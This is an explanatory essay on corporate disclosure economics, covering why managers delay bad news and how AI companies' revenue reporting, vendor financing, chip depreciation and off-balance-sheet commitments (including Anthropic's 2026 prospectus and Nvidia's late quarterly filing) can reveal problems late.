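High uncertainty about AI companies does not in itself make silence more common. If the range of values in the example were 0 to 200, every threshold would double and managers would hide bad news exactly as often, but the errors would be twice as large in money. Smith proves that greater uncertainty also leaves the frequency of silence unchanged when values follow a bell curve.

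### Why bad announcements come together

Companies in the same industry tend to issue profit warnings in clusters after bad news about the market, but good news doesn't set off a similar cluster of good announcements. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Peter DeMarzo* (2012) gives the crash of 2008 as an example. Viral Acharya, Peter DeMarzo and Ilan Kremer explained the pattern in 2011 with a version of Dye's model in which managers choose when to publish.

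If q is 50%, silent companies sell for 41.4. If an industry report then shows that no company can be worth more than 60, the average value of the uninformed companies falls from 50 to 30, and the same calculation with a range of 0 to 60 gives a new threshold of 24.9. A manager hiding a value of 35 gained from silence when the price was 41.4 but would lose from it at 24.9, so the manager publishes. Every other manager hiding a value between 24.9 and 41.4 does the same. These managers are 40% of those hiding bad news, and they all publish on the same day, although their troubles may be months old.

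Before the report comes out, managers have a reason to delay even fairly good news, because they cannot take back an announcement. Suppose a manager knows that the company is worth 45. Publishing now would raise its price from 41.4 to 45. But if the manager waits and a good report lifts the price of silent companies to 55, the company's price will be higher than if it had published. If the report is bad, the manager can still publish then. Acharya's *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* calls the possible result an "information blackout", a period before the public news in which companies volunteer nothing.

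AI companies all rely on the same demand for AI, so a disappointing report from one could prompt several others to publish. A leak may have a weaker effect, because its accuracy is uncertain. In the model of Guttman and Kremer (2024), outside news may be real or fake, and managers must decide whether to publish before they see it. They always publish very good values, always hide very bad ones, and publish those in between only some of the time, so investors cannot work out exactly what silence means.

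News that is bad for the whole industry is harder to hide, because a single company can reveal it for everyone. Jonathan Rogers, Catherine Schrand and Sarah Zechman looked for tacit collusion, in which managers all keep quiet without an explicit agreement. According to Outlook Business' *Mum is the word*, they found only 11 to 18 cases among 735 combinations of industry and year, or about 2%. Such silence was more likely in industries where managers had a lot to gain from share prices, as they do at AI companies. Two years after such silence, sales growth was lower and write-offs were larger, which suggests that the managers had been hiding bad news.

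### Evidence that managers delay bad news

Researchers can't observe withheld news directly, so Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, compared how stock prices react to good and bad announcements. Suppose a company's value rises by $6 a share over three months, and its managers hint at $4 of the gain along the way. The eventual announcement then moves the price by only $2. If the value instead falls by $6 and they keep quiet, the announcement moves the price by the full $6. A larger reaction to bad news than to good news is therefore a sign that managers held the bad news back.

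Kothari and colleagues measured how far a share's return departed from normal when the company changed its dividend or issued an earnings forecast, according to *The Effect of News*, a review of their paper. Share prices reacted more to bad news than to good news, and the researchers concluded that managers on average delay bad news. The gap narrowed after Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule from 2000 that stopped companies from giving important news to favored investors first. This fits their interpretation, because when managers can no longer leak good news, more of its effect on the share price comes at the announcement.

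The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that good and bad news would otherwise move prices equally. Mashruwala, Mashruwala and Sarath (2010), in *Short-Sales Constraints, Investor Disagreement, and the Asymmetric Market Reaction to Earnings News*, found that prices reacted more to bad news than to good where short selling was difficult and investors disagreed about a company's worth. Under those conditions optimists set the price, so bad news lowers it sharply even if managers publish promptly. The stronger reaction to bad news may therefore come from slow price adjustment, even without any delay in disclosure.

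*Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?* (Kim, 2019) tests this more directly, using unusually heavy short selling as a sign that a company has bad news its managers have not yet revealed. Managers of these companies issued fewer negative forecasts and reported fewer bad events to the regulator. This tendency was weaker where they faced a higher risk of being sued, and stronger where they had more reason to support the share price. However, short sellers may be mistaken, and if they are right, at least some investors already know the news.

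CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pros and Cons of Disclosing News in Distressed Organizations* (2022) reports that managers publish fewer earnings forecasts as financial distress deepens. One reason could be that managers who expect to lose their jobs anyway have little to fear from penalties for withholding news. But the managers of a failing company may also have little idea of next year's earnings. Dye's model depends on investors being unable to tell these two explanations apart, which matters for AI companies with heavy debts. Mukherjee, Wang and Okur found in 2025 that highly able managers report bad news more slowly than others, so a founder's talent does not guarantee candor.

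However, managers often do publish bad news. Jeremy Bertomeu, Iván Marinovic and Paul Ma estimated in 2020 how often voluntary disclosure models would produce forecasts of bad news, and Smith reports that the models could not explain how common those forecasts are. The models assume that managers care only about today's share price, but managers also worry about lawsuits and about whether investors will believe them next time. The worry about being believed should be much stronger at an AI company that expects to raise money every year than at one that is raising money for the last time.

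### Hidden bad news and crashes

If managers hold back bad news, it should eventually come out all at once. *R-Squared Around the World* (Jin and Myers, 2004) models how this happens. Suppose outside investors think a company produces $100 million of cash a year. They accept $50 million in dividends, and the insiders keep the rest. Cash then drops to $70 million for a reason outsiders cannot see. If the insiders cut the dividend, investors may take over the company and dismiss them, so the insiders still pay $50 million and keep only $20 million. If cash falls further, they absorb the losses until running the company is no longer worth it to them. Then they give up, and all the bad news comes out.

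Most AI companies pay little or no dividend, but Jin and Myers point out that the payment in their model could equally be an increase in the company's visible assets. Managers might similarly strain to meet any target that investors watch, such as revenue growth.

Jin and Myers tested the model on share returns from 1990 to 2001. Their data covered 40 stock markets, according to a review by Yamamoto. Individual companies' shares more often fell sharply relative to the market in countries where companies were less transparent. But these countries differ from others in many ways, so the comparison cannot show that hidden news caused the falls.

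Hutton, Marcus and Tehranian (2008) compared American companies in *Opaque Financial Reports, R-Square, and Crash Risk*. They measured opacity by accruals, the part of reported profit that the company hasn't yet received or paid in cash.

1. They estimated the accruals that would be normal for each company and took the rest as a sign that managers were manipulating earnings. They added up these abnormal amounts over three years, ignoring whether they were positive or negative.
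2. For each week they worked out how much of the share's return was left after allowing for movements in the market and the industry.
3. They counted a crash if, in any week of the year, this return fell more than 3.09 standard deviations below the company's average. If returns followed a bell curve, this would happen in 0.1% of weeks, and so to 1 − 0.999⁵², or about 5%, of companies each year.

Hutton and colleagues found that share prices crashed more often at companies with opaque accounts, but that the link seemed to fade after 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened American accounting rules. *Opaque financial reports and R2* (2013) revised other parts of their work after adjusting abnormal accruals for company performance.

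The most serious challenge to the original result came later, from Andreou, Lambertides and Magidou (2022). In *A Critique of the Agency Theory Viewpoint of Stock Price Crash Risk*, they reproduced the result for 1991 to 2005 but found no link between opacity and crashes from 1974 to 2019, or from 2003 to 2019. Among larger companies, the share suffering a crash rose from 17% in 2009 to 27% in 2019, while the opacity of accounts fell by about 19%, so something other than manipulated accounts must explain most of that rise.

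They also tested a theory by Efraim Benmelech, Eugene Kandel and Pietro Veronesi, in which chief executives conceal a slowdown by continuing to invest as if growth were still fast. The theory is worrying for the AI industry, which is spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. Over the full period, companies that invested more than their prospects seemed to justify crashed slightly more often. By their estimate, a company with a typical 14.7% chance of a crash would have a chance of about 15.3% if its overinvestment were one standard deviation higher. From 2003 onward, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

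These results weaken the claim that hidden news causes most crashes, but AI companies could still be hiding bad news. Accruals can show that managers have adjusted profits, but not that they are keeping quiet about a customer's plans or a disappointing model. The definition of a crash also excludes market-wide falls, which need a different theory, and industry-wide falls, so if every AI company's shares halved in the same week, few would count. It can also exclude large falls in volatile shares. If a share's weekly returns have a standard deviation of 8%, it has to lose about 25% in a week, after allowing for market and industry movements, to count as a crash.

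### Good news that managers withhold

Managers hide good news as well as bad, so a silent company may be underpriced rather than overpriced. Smith distinguishes good news that would encourage rivals from good news that would discourage them. A neocloud that finds customers willing to pay double for its chips has a reason to keep quiet, because rivals who heard would build more data centers. If it has instead found a way to run its chips at half the cost, it gains by saying so, since investors will pay more for its shares and rivals may hold back.

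Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton studied when companies hide good news in a 1990 model with one established company and one possible entrant. If entry is cheap or the entrant is already optimistic, the established company publishes everything, because the entrant will probably come in anyway. The established company benefits from hiding good news only if entry is expensive and the entrant is doubtful. Entering the AI industry is expensive, but optimism about demand is widespread, so AI companies have less reason than usual to hide good news about demand.

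Good news also tends to come out sooner because managers profit from it when they sell shares. In the model of *Not Only What But also When*, managers are more likely to publish early if they care more about the short-term share price, for example before issuing new shares or debt. AI companies raise money often, so their managers frequently have this incentive.

Even if managers hid good and bad news equally, the errors would cancel only for an investor who owns every company. Suppose two companies each sell at a valuation of $50 billion, but one is secretly worth $30 billion and the other $70 billion. Someone who owns both has paid the right total. But if each company then raises $10 billion at that valuation, new investors get a sixth of each. At fair prices, they would have received a quarter of the weaker company and an eighth of the stronger one.

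## What AI companies' accounts reveal late

Accounts can be accurate and still show bad news months or years after it happens. Accounting rules determine when a sale counts as revenue, how many years a machine's cost is spread over, and when a promise to pay counts as a debt. Most of these rules leave managers some choice, which matters a lot at AI companies because they grow fast, buy expensive equipment and sign very long contracts.

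### Run-rate and recognized revenue

Recognized revenue is what a company has earned over a past period under accounting rules. AI companies more often announce run-rate revenue, and at a growing company the two figures are far apart. Anthropic recognized about $4.6 billion of revenue in 2025 but was announcing a run-rate of more than $9 billion by then, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (董, 2026). OpenAI expected to end 2026 with a run-rate of at least $70 billion but to recognize only about $35 billion over the year.

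Suppose a company earns $1 billion in January and its revenue grows 10% a month. In December it earns $2.85 billion, a run-rate of $34.2 billion, but its revenue for the whole year is only $21.4 billion. If it then earns $2.85 billion in every month of the second year, its run-rate stops rising immediately, but its annual accounts show revenue of $34.2 billion, 60% more than in the first year. Even its quarterly accounts for January to March show 10% growth over the previous quarter.

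The run-rate is therefore the more current figure, but no law requires companies to publish it. Managers can announce one after a record month and say nothing after a poor one, so people keep using the record figure. In October, Mills (2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion, $20 billion less than previously reported, so anyone relying on the earlier reports had a number 40% too high.

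Anthropic's figures show how much can disappear between two announcements. In July it announced a run-rate of $65 billion, or about $5.4 billion a month, as Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* worked out. At the end of October it reported about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). These two figures suggest steady, rapid growth. But Anthropic's recognized revenue from July to September averaged $5.65 billion a month, only 4% above the July rate, so it probably grew slowly over the summer and then jumped in October. (Companies define run-rate themselves, so the comparison is approximate.)

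A run-rate also multiplies revenue that may not recur. If a customer pays $300 million for a single project in December, the run-rate based on that month rises by $3.6 billion. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, compared paying attention to such figures with studying a kindergartner's report card. A commentary in Fortune criticized AI companies for counting one-off and usage-based contracts in "annual recurring revenue", a term that used to mean subscriptions. Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from customers who pay for what they use.

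### Sales through cloud partners

Many customers buy Anthropic's models through Amazon's or Google's cloud. The cloud company collects the payment and keeps a fee. Anthropic books the whole payment as revenue and the fee as a marketing cost, which accountants call gross booking. OpenAI books only the share it receives from partners such as Microsoft, which is net booking. Gross booking is correct for a company that is the "principal" in a sale, and Anthropic argues that it qualifies because it sets the price and delivers the service.

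For example, suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $16, and running the model costs $40. The AI company's profit is $44 whether it books revenue gross or net, but its revenue is $100 under gross booking and $84 under net booking. An investor who values AI companies at 20 times revenue would therefore value the same business at $2,000 or $1,680.

Anthropic's fees were about that size. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. In 2025 about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's sales, 47% of the total, went through Amazon and Google, and it paid them about $351 million. Subtracting those fees would have lowered its reported revenue by about 8%. OpenAI had told investors and staff that Anthropic's practice of counting such sales before fees inflated its revenue by billions of dollars. The 2025 fees were too small for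 that, but if they stayed the same share of revenue, they would have reached about $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

Converting OpenAI's revenue to the gross method is much harder. Suppose a developer reports $10 billion received from partners. Customers paid $12.5 billion if the partners kept 20% of the total, and $50 billion if they kept 80%. In October investors tried to put the two companies' revenue on the same basis and concluded that they did not have enough information.

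Gross booking can also hide a fall in the share of sales that a company keeps. Amazon and Google handled 11% of Anthropic's sales in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. If a company's total sales stayed at $100 million while the share sold through the clouds rose from 11% to 47%, its fees, at 16% of those cloud sales, would rise from $1.8 million to $7.5 million. Under gross booking, revenue would stay the same and the higher fees would appear only in marketing costs, whereas under net booking revenue would fall from $98.2 million to $92.5 million. Damodaran accepts either method as long as a company sticks to it.

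Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) raised the question of whether Anthropic books cloud sales gross in June, after the company had confidentially submitted its draft filing to the regulator. Investors could not check the answer in a public filing until late October, when Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, First Read* (2026) confirmed that it does. They still cannot check this for OpenAI.

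### Suppliers that finance their customers

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a start-up, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips. The chips cost $2.5 billion to make. That year the chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of profit, and it owns shares it values at $10 billion. But the revenue only returned the cash it had invested, so after paying to make the chips it has $2.5 billion less cash than before.

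If the start-up finds enough paying customers, its shares keep their value and the chipmaker's profit was real. If the start-up fails three years later, the chipmaker writes off $10 billion. It has lost $2.5 billion overall, but it reported a $7.5 billion profit three years before the write-off. In the meantime, investors who valued the chipmaker at 25 times its profit would have added $187.5 billion to its market value.

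Nvidia is the main current case of a supplier financing its customers, with stakes in CoreWeave, OpenAI and Anthropic. CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips and rents them to OpenAI, so Nvidia has financed both the company that buys the chips and the company that uses them. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the ECB's view that such deals inflate the expected revenue of both the chipmaker and the cloud company, because their own financing creates part of the demand.

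Investments in customers can also raise profits when the customers' valuations rise. The ECB noted that "other income" at Alphabet and Amazon comes from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic. If a company owns 10% of a start-up whose valuation rises from $400 billion to $900 billion, it can report a gain of $50 billion without receiving any cash. If the valuation later falls, the company reports a loss. Amazon and Google are also Anthropic's suppliers, distributors and competitors. PitchBook (2026) warned that if either pulled back after the listing, Anthropic would lose both revenue and the support of a large shareholder.

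Nvidia rejects the criticism. It told analysts in November 2025 that it does not rely on financing its customers to increase revenue, that its investments are small compared with its sales, and that customers pay within 53 days on average. Its size partly supports this, since a $10 billion investment that came back entirely as orders would be less than 9% of its latest quarterly revenue. Listed companies also report how much they invest, so sceptics can subtract that amount from revenue.

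A sceptic can subtract a supplier's investment in a customer from its sales to that customer, but cannot see how much of the customer's other spending depends on the investment. A start-up that receives $10 billion from Nvidia may find it easy to borrow another $30 billion from lenders who take Nvidia's involvement as a good sign. If it spends it all on Nvidia's chips, the investment has produced $40 billion of orders, and subtracting $10 billion misses most of the effect.

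Suppliers did something similar in the telecoms boom around 2000. Lucent and Nortel, the leading North American makers of telephone equipment, lent new telecoms companies money to buy equipment from the two suppliers. Lucent agreed to lend one of these companies, Winstar, up to $2 billion, and Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001. An American bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could report higher quarterly revenue. Lucent and Nortel booked their sales during the boom, and the losses on the loans followed when customers ran out of money.

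Nvidia is safer than Lucent was, because hyperscalers with large profits from other businesses buy a large part of its chips, whereas Lucent's borrowers were mostly weak companies. But losses on Nvidia's investments could take longer to appear than Lucent's did. Lucent made loans, and a borrower that misses a payment reveals its trouble on a known date. Nvidia mostly buys shares, which a start-up does not have to repay.

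### How long chips last

A company that buys chips spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them, instead of deducting it all from the first year's profit. Accountants call this depreciation. Depreciating $100 billion of chips over three years reduces profit by $33.3 billion a year, and over six years by $16.7 billion a year. Using six years instead of three therefore raises profit by $16.7 billion a year for the first three years, then lowers it by the same amount for the next three, when chips depreciated over three years would have no cost left to deduct.

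For a single purchase, the effect reverses after three years. A company that buys more every year can put off the reversal for as long as its spending keeps growing. The table shows how much higher a company's profit is when it uses six years instead of three, in billions of dollars.

| Year | One purchase of $100 billion | $100 billion every year | $100 billion, then 50% more each year |
|---|---|---|---|
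| 1 | +16.7 | +16.7 | +16.7 |
| 2 | +16.7 | +33.3 | +41.7 |
| 3 | +16.7 | +50.0 | +79.2 |
| 4 | −16.7 | +33.3 | +102.1 |
| 5 | −16.7 | +16.7 | +136.5 |
| 6 | −16.7 | 0.0 | +188.0 |

The four big hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing faster than 50% a year, so the last column is closest to their position. If chips last only three years, the error in the hyperscalers' profits is growing, and it will start to reverse when spending slows. That bad news would probably come at the same time as disappointing demand for AI.

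Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that the hyperscalers write off their chips too slowly. They spread the cost over five or six years, he said, but the chips go out of date in two or three because Nvidia releases better ones so often. He estimated that the hyperscalers would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

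Nvidia replied that its customers write chips off over four to six years because they use them for that long, and that chips from 2020 were still in heavy use. CoreWeave's chief executive said that its chips of that generation were all rented out. The hyperscalers disagree about how long the write-off period should be. At the start of 2025 Meta lengthened the period for most of its servers to five and a half years, which cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Amazon shortened the period for some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development.

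Burry treats a chip as worthless once a better one exists, which is too strict, since an old chip can still do useful work. But the replies to him don't settle how long chips stay profitable, because a chip can be fully rented at a quarter of its original price, and during a shortage someone will use almost any chip. Nobody will know until supply catches up with demand. Companies publish their write-off periods, so outsiders can redo the calculation, as Burry did, but what each generation of chips earns is private.

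Accounting rules also require companies to write down equipment that has lost value, but the American test is lenient. It compares the equipment's value in the accounts with the total cash the company expects from it, without discounting future cash. Suppose a company values its chips at $50 billion in its accounts and expects them to bring in $17 billion a year for three more years. The total is $51 billion, so the company writes nothing off, even though that cash is worth only $42.3 billion today at a discount rate of 10%. If the forecast falls to $16 billion a year, the total is $48 billion and the chips fail the test. The company must then write them down to about $39.8 billion, the discounted value of the new forecast, and report a loss of $10.2 billion. Most of that loss had built up over the years before the forecast fell.

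### Commitments off the balance sheet

Under American accounting rules, a company adds a lease to the debts on its balance sheet only when it starts using the building or the chips. Suppose a company signs a 15-year lease, at $2 billion a year, on a data center that will open in two years. It has promised to pay $30 billion, but the lease won't appear on its balance sheet until the data center opens. The company will then report a liability of about $19.4 billion, the present value of the payments at 6%. If demand for AI collapses before then, the company will still have to pay for a building it doesn't need, but its reported debts won't yet include the lease.

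In November 2026 the ECB estimated that such commitments came to more than $4 trillion in that year's second quarter at eight companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic. That was well above the debts and other liabilities on their balance sheets. A day earlier the US Federal Reserve had counted more than $3 trillion at seven big technology companies, according to Lichtenberg. The Fed's total included leases that had not started, contracts that require payment whether or not the customer uses the service, and guarantees of an asset's future value. The totals differ because the central banks chose different companies and methods.

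*The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga and five colleagues at the ECB, 2026) compares these arrangements with the run-up to 2008. The owner of a data center borrows from banks, bond investors or private funds against a hyperscaler's promise to pay rent. The hyperscaler takes on the risk of a debtor, but the loan appears in someone else's accounts. For example, Meta built its $27 billion Hyperion data center in Louisiana through a joint venture 80% owned by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, which kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet. If earnings disappoint, the economists expect the whole debt to move gradually onto the hyperscalers' balance sheets.

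There are three reasons not to read $4 trillion as a hidden debt. Companies disclose most of these commitments in the notes to their accounts, where the ECB found them, so investors can find them too. Much of the money is due far in the future. About $448 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall between 2031 and 2045, and if it paid them in equal yearly amounts, they would be worth only about $155 billion today at a discount rate of 10%. The total may also count some spending twice. Anthropic has promised to pay Google for computing, and Google may lease buildings and order chips to provide it. The total would then include both companies' commitments, even though Anthropic's payments would help cover Google's.

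The second example differs from the first. Investors learn quickly about a lease that managers mention only in a note, but it may take longer to affect the share price because many investors compare companies by the debt on their balance sheets.

### What Anthropic's prospectus changed

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), on 26 October and added third-quarter results on 2 November. Reporters had already obtained drafts, and Kedrosky (2026) observed in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* that most of the figures that drew attention had leaked weeks earlier. The table compares some of the earlier figures with the filings.

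| Figure | What outsiders had | What the filings gave | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter | $10.9 billion expected in June | $11.6 billion | Better |
| Cash | Nearly $127 billion of capital "deployed" | $131 billion still on hand in June | Much better |
| Net loss, first half | No reliable figure | $80.7 billion | Looked far worse than it was |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 11%, from a leak | 15% | Better |
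| Computing commitments | More than $417 billion in early 2026 | $895.4 billion | Much larger |

In June, Fortune (2026) reported Bloomberg's expectation for the second quarter and its forecast of Anthropic's first profitable quarter. Both were slightly cautious, since Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million.

Before Anthropic's filing, PitchBook wrote that the company had not generated any cumulative free cash flow, which is the cash left after paying for operations and investments. This was true but misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used up only about $10 billion since it was founded. Its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion. Kedrosky was less impressed, because $1.1 billion of the half-year's income was interest on the money it had raised.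 This interest exceeded the operating loss of $693 million and will disappear as Anthropic spends the cash.

The most startling figure was the net loss, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, called one of the largest half-year losses any company has ever recorded. Nolan explained that $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Suppose investors lend a company $10 billion in notes that convert at a fixed price, and the company's valuation then doubles. The notes are now worth $20 billion, so the company reports a $10 billion loss, though it has paid out no money. Anthropic's charge was large because its valuation had risen. The charge reflects a real cost to the other shareholders, who own a smaller part of a more valuable company, but it isn't a sign that the business is doing badly. By the end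 of September the net loss for the year had reached $104 billion, of which $94 billion was this kind of charge, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

The main unwelcome surprise was the size of Anthropic's commitments. The October version of its S-1 left the total blank (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*), so readers had to add up individual contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, arrived at as much as $750 billion. The November amendment gave $895.4 billion, and a further filing a week later raised the total to $900.9 billion. Some of the increase came from newly signed contracts rather than late disclosure. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between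 the first two versions (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), about $213.8 billion of the total is in contracts that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions, which leaves around $680 billion that is firmer. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without fixed amounts. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months from September 2026, which is 86% of its run-rate revenue at the end of October.

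Anthropic's customers have promised much less in return. As of June, they had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, Kahn reported, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could survive a bad year, but a long slump would be much more dangerous.

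Outsiders could have learned of one of these contracts earlier from SpaceX's prospectus. It revealed that Anthropic was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for a data center in Memphis, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. When companies depend on each other this heavily, one company's required disclosures can reveal the other's contracts.

The October version also gave third-quarter revenue only indirectly, as 86 times the revenue of late 2024. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that this was about $16.9 billion, and that Anthropic had added fewer dollars of revenue than in the previous quarter. Some readers accused the company of hiding a weak quarter. Mowshowitz disagreed, because 26 days is too short to prepare full accounts to the standard a prospectus requires. He expected the results in the next amendment, and they came a week later.

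Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Growth in the first quarter had been 132%, according to a CNBC report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*. The company's operating profit had also become a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under long contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Lower prices and discounts reduced revenue growth by $600 million.

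The full accounts came out 33 days after the quarter ended, though anyone who followed the news had seen leaked figures sooner. More than 80% of third-quarter revenue came from models Anthropic had released in the previous six months, a figure the leaks had not publicized and one Kedrosky thought readers had paid too little attention to. If a rival's next model is better, most of that revenue could move quickly, and a forecast based on past growth would not show the risk.

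### Nvidia's late report

Listed American companies file a detailed quarterly report, the 10-Q, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Nvidia usually files it on the day it announces its results. In November it announced results on the 17th without filing the report, and on 4 December, the deadline, it sent the SEC a notice that the report would be late. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia misses 10-Q deadline after finding ‘material weaknesses’ in controls*, described the notice, which has four main points:

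- Nvidia plans to file within the five extra days that the rules allow.
- It has found "material weaknesses" in its internal controls over financial reporting. A material weakness is a flaw in a company's checks that leaves a reasonable possibility of a serious error in its accounts going unnoticed.
- Senior managers failed to report relationships that they should have reported, and did not "set an appropriate tone at the top".
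- Investors can no longer rely on the auditor PwC's earlier opinion that the controls worked.

Nvidia's independent directors opened an investigation on 8 November and hired outside lawyers to run it. The investigation covers possible breaches of American law, company policy and export controls, and managers' links to people formerly at two companies in the chip trade, Megaspeed and Super Micro Computer. It was still under way on 4 December, and CBS News' *Nvidia delays SEC quarterly report as it investigates "material weaknesses"* (2026) reported that it was not yet known whether anyone had broken the law or company policy.

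A company that misses the deadline has to send the SEC such a notice, so the notice does not mean that the regulator suspects fraud. A material weakness does not mean that any figure is wrong either. Nobody has shown that Nvidia misstated its revenue or profit, and its customers' reports of their spending on chips provide some independent support for its sales. But an auditor's opinion on controls is one of the main reasons outsiders trust a company's figures without checking them, and investors had relied on PwC's opinion until Nvidia withdrew it.

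The missing 10-Q would normally give details that the results announcement leaves out, including the company's investments, guarantees and purchase commitments. Investors need these figures to judge how much of Nvidia's revenue depends on money that Nvidia itself provided.

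## Who gains from high expectations

Managers who want a high share price can promote the company as well as keep quiet about bad news. Hype is promotion that raises expectations beyond what the promoter's own evidence supports.

Suppose a founder privately forecasts that next year's sales will most likely be $200 million, with a 10% chance of $1 billion. A founder who tells investors that sales "could reach $1 billion" and leaves out the odds is hyping the company. Claiming to have signed $1 billion of contracts that don't exist is fraud, because it is a false statement of fact made to get money. A founder who believes a forecast of $1 billion is a sincere optimist, even if the forecast is absurd.

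Investors may hear the same claims from people who exaggerate deliberately and people who are sincerely optimistic. To tell them apart, investors would need internal forecasts or e-mails, which usually come out only in court. Even insiders disagree about why forecasts are inflated. Rasmusen (1992) cites a survey of Fortune 500 companies in which 80% of respondents thought the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high. Of these, 37% blamed intent and 36% blamed inexperience.

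Sincere optimism can make an industry overpriced even without hype. If twenty founders estimate the size of the same market, and the most optimistic raise the most money, the founders of the biggest companies will mostly be people who guessed too high. Promoters who hype also have a motive to overestimate, so they tend to err on the high side and have little reason to correct their errors.

### What each party stands to gain

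High expectations help founders raise money cheaply, recruit staff and persuade suppliers to reserve scarce chips for them, so hype can help bring about the success it predicts. The risk comes at the next funding round, when investors compare the results with what the founder promised, but a founder who would run out of money without making the promise has little to lose.

Employees often receive much of their pay in shares. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. An engineer who publicly doubts the product risks losing their job and any unvested shares. But employees who cannot sell for years gain little from a temporarily high price.

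A typical venture fund charges its investors 2% a year for ten years, plus 20% of any profit. The managers of a $1 billion fund therefore collect $200 million even if every investment fails. They usually start raising the next fund after three or four years, before most of the start-ups in the first have gone public or been sold, so investors have to judge the managers largely on estimated values. If enthusiasm for AI lets them raise $3 billion for the second fund, they collect another $600 million in fees. If the final results are poor, they would lose their share of the profit and perhaps the chance to raise a later fund, but only years afterward.

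A supplier that owns shares in its customers gains from high expectations through both its orders and the value of those shares, which is one reason circular financing worries regulators. It also has more to lose than most promoters, because it may build factories for demand that never arrives.

The banks that organize a stock market listing, known as underwriters, earn a percentage of the money raised. At 2%, the bank earns $200 million on a $10 billion sale, $160 million on an $8 billion sale and nothing if the sale is cancelled. It therefore has more to gain from completing the sale than from getting the highest possible price. It also has reasons not to exaggerate the company's prospects, because it will need the same fund managers to buy shares in later sales and investors can sue it over a misleading prospectus.

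Journalists gain readers from exciting stories and may lose access to companies they criticize. Utpal Bhattacharya and three colleagues tested how much press coverage contributed to the dot-com boom by classifying 171,488 news items about 458 listed internet companies and 458 comparable companies. Coverage of the internet companies was more positive while prices were rising and more negative after the peak. But coverage explained only 2.9% of the difference in returns between the two groups up to the peak, so the press seems to have followed the boom much more than it contributed to it.

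### Why managers inflate results that investors already discount

An investor who knows these incentives can discount what managers announce. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers may inflate results anyway. The example below follows the steps of his model with invented figures.

1. Earnings have a lasting part and a temporary part, and investors cannot see them separately. When this year's earnings rise by $1, investors raise their forecast for every future year by a fraction of that, say 20 cents.
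2. Managers can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's in ways outsiders cannot see, such as cutting customer support. They start with the cheapest methods. Suppose the first $10 million costs $11.5 million next year, the second $13 million, the third $14.5 million and the fourth $16 million.
3. Managers will sell some of their shares soon after the results. Suppose a founder owns the whole company, will sell 10% of it, and uses a discount rate of 10%. The company pays out all its earnings each year.
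4. An extra $1 of earnings this year gives the founder $1 in cash. Investors also expect 20 cents more in every future year, which adds $2 to the company's price, and the founder receives 10% of that. The total gain is $1.20.
5. The founder will own 90% of the company next year. At the third method's cost of $1.45 for each dollar, the founder's loss is 1.45 × 0.9/1.1, or $1.19 in today's money, so the third method is just worth using. The fourth would cost $1.31, so the founder stops at three.

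In general, managers continue until the amount lost next year for another dollar today reaches

(1 + r)/(1 − s) × (1 + s × w/r)

where r is the discount rate, s is the fraction of shares they will sell, and w is the weight that investors put on current earnings. In the example this comes to $1.47. A founder who never intended to sell would stop at $1.10 and use none of the methods.

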